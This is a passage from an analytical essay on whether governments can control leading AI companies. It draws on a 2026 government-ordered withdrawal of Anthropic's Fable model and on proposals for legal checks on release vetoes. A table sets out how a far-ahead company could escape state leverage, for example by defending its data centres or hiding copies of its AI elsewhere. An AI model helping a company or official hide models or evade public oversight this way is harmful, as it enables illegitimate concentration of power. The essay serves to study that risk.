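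This was a clear case of power in Weber's sense, since the government got its way despite the company's resistance. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei had turned down earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic obeyed the order but said publicly that it was wrong. OpenAI also complied with a government request two weeks later, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and released it widely only after officials approved.

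The government had many sources of leverage, and most of them would be weaker against a company far ahead of everyone else.

| Government's advantage in June 2026 | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| Other companies had models nearly as good | No substitute comes close to the leader's AI |
| The armed forces had other suppliers | The army and police depend on the leader's AI |
| Anthropic needed customers and investors, and was preparing to sell shares to the public | The company can finance itself from uses of AI that the government cannot easily stop |
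| Employees could refuse to break the law | AI does their work and obeys the chief executive |
| Officials could find the offices and data centres | The company can defend them, or hide copies of its AI elsewhere |

Fable 5 was only slightly better than other companies' public models, and the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government could therefore do without Fable for a few weeks. Withdrawing the model would have been much harder if the government had depended on it in the way Cotra fears.

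The order also left much of Anthropic's internal work alone. According to the company, it didn't stop American employees from using the models. An intelligence explosion would take place inside a company, so a government that wanted to prevent one would have to control research as well as sales. The episode shows that the state was much stronger than a leading AI company in June 2026, but it didn't test the state's power over a company with a decisive capability lead.

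Even then, the government's power had limits. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign customers would be less willing to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. A long ban on a more important model would have harmed the country more. Export controls also don't restrict capable models that other countries build. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, though it can regulate AI at home.

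### Whether state control removes the concentration

If the government can overrule every AI company, a chief executive is unlikely to rule the country, but someone in the government might. The Center for American Progress complains that the president now decides, in near-total secrecy, which powerful models companies may release and who gets them first. It says an administration could, for example, secretly approve its own party's national committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the opposition. An official could also delay one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

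These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders cannot easily rule them out. The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing new models in August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

Whether state control divides power depends on what the state controls. If officials can only block a release, the company and the government each have a veto, so neither can carry out an abuse that needs both. Suppose a given chief executive and a given president each have a 10 per cent chance of trying to misuse the AI. If misuse needs both and their choices are independent, the chance is 1 per cent. If one person controls both the company and the government's veto, the chance is 10 per cent. The choices may not be independent, because a president and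 a chief executive could make a deal. Forethought estimates that such an alliance is one of the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power.

Anthropic's refusal over surveillance and autonomous weapons shows that a company can check the state's power, though the government's response shows how much a company can lose by doing so. A company that fears losing permission to sell its next model may be less willing to refuse later requests, and the government's veto over releases could gradually become control over what the AI does. Full nationalisation would remove the company's check. It could also alarm other countries, because a government project to build superintelligence would look much more like a bid for a strategic monopoly than a commercial product would.

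Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress want Congress to replace informal pressure with law. The Center would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Amodei had also called for a power to block unacceptably dangerous models, with safeguards against political favouritism. Such rules would divide control among institutions that can check one another, rather than transfer it from one office to another.

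These rules could also fail because courts move too slowly. The June controls lasted 18 days, and a court often needs longer than that to decide a disputed technical case. If AI capability doubled every month, the leader's AI would become 64 times as capable during a six-month case. What happened during the case would then matter more than the ruling. A president could hold back a company for months without good reason if the model stayed off by default, but if research continued, the company might no longer need to obey the ruling when it came.
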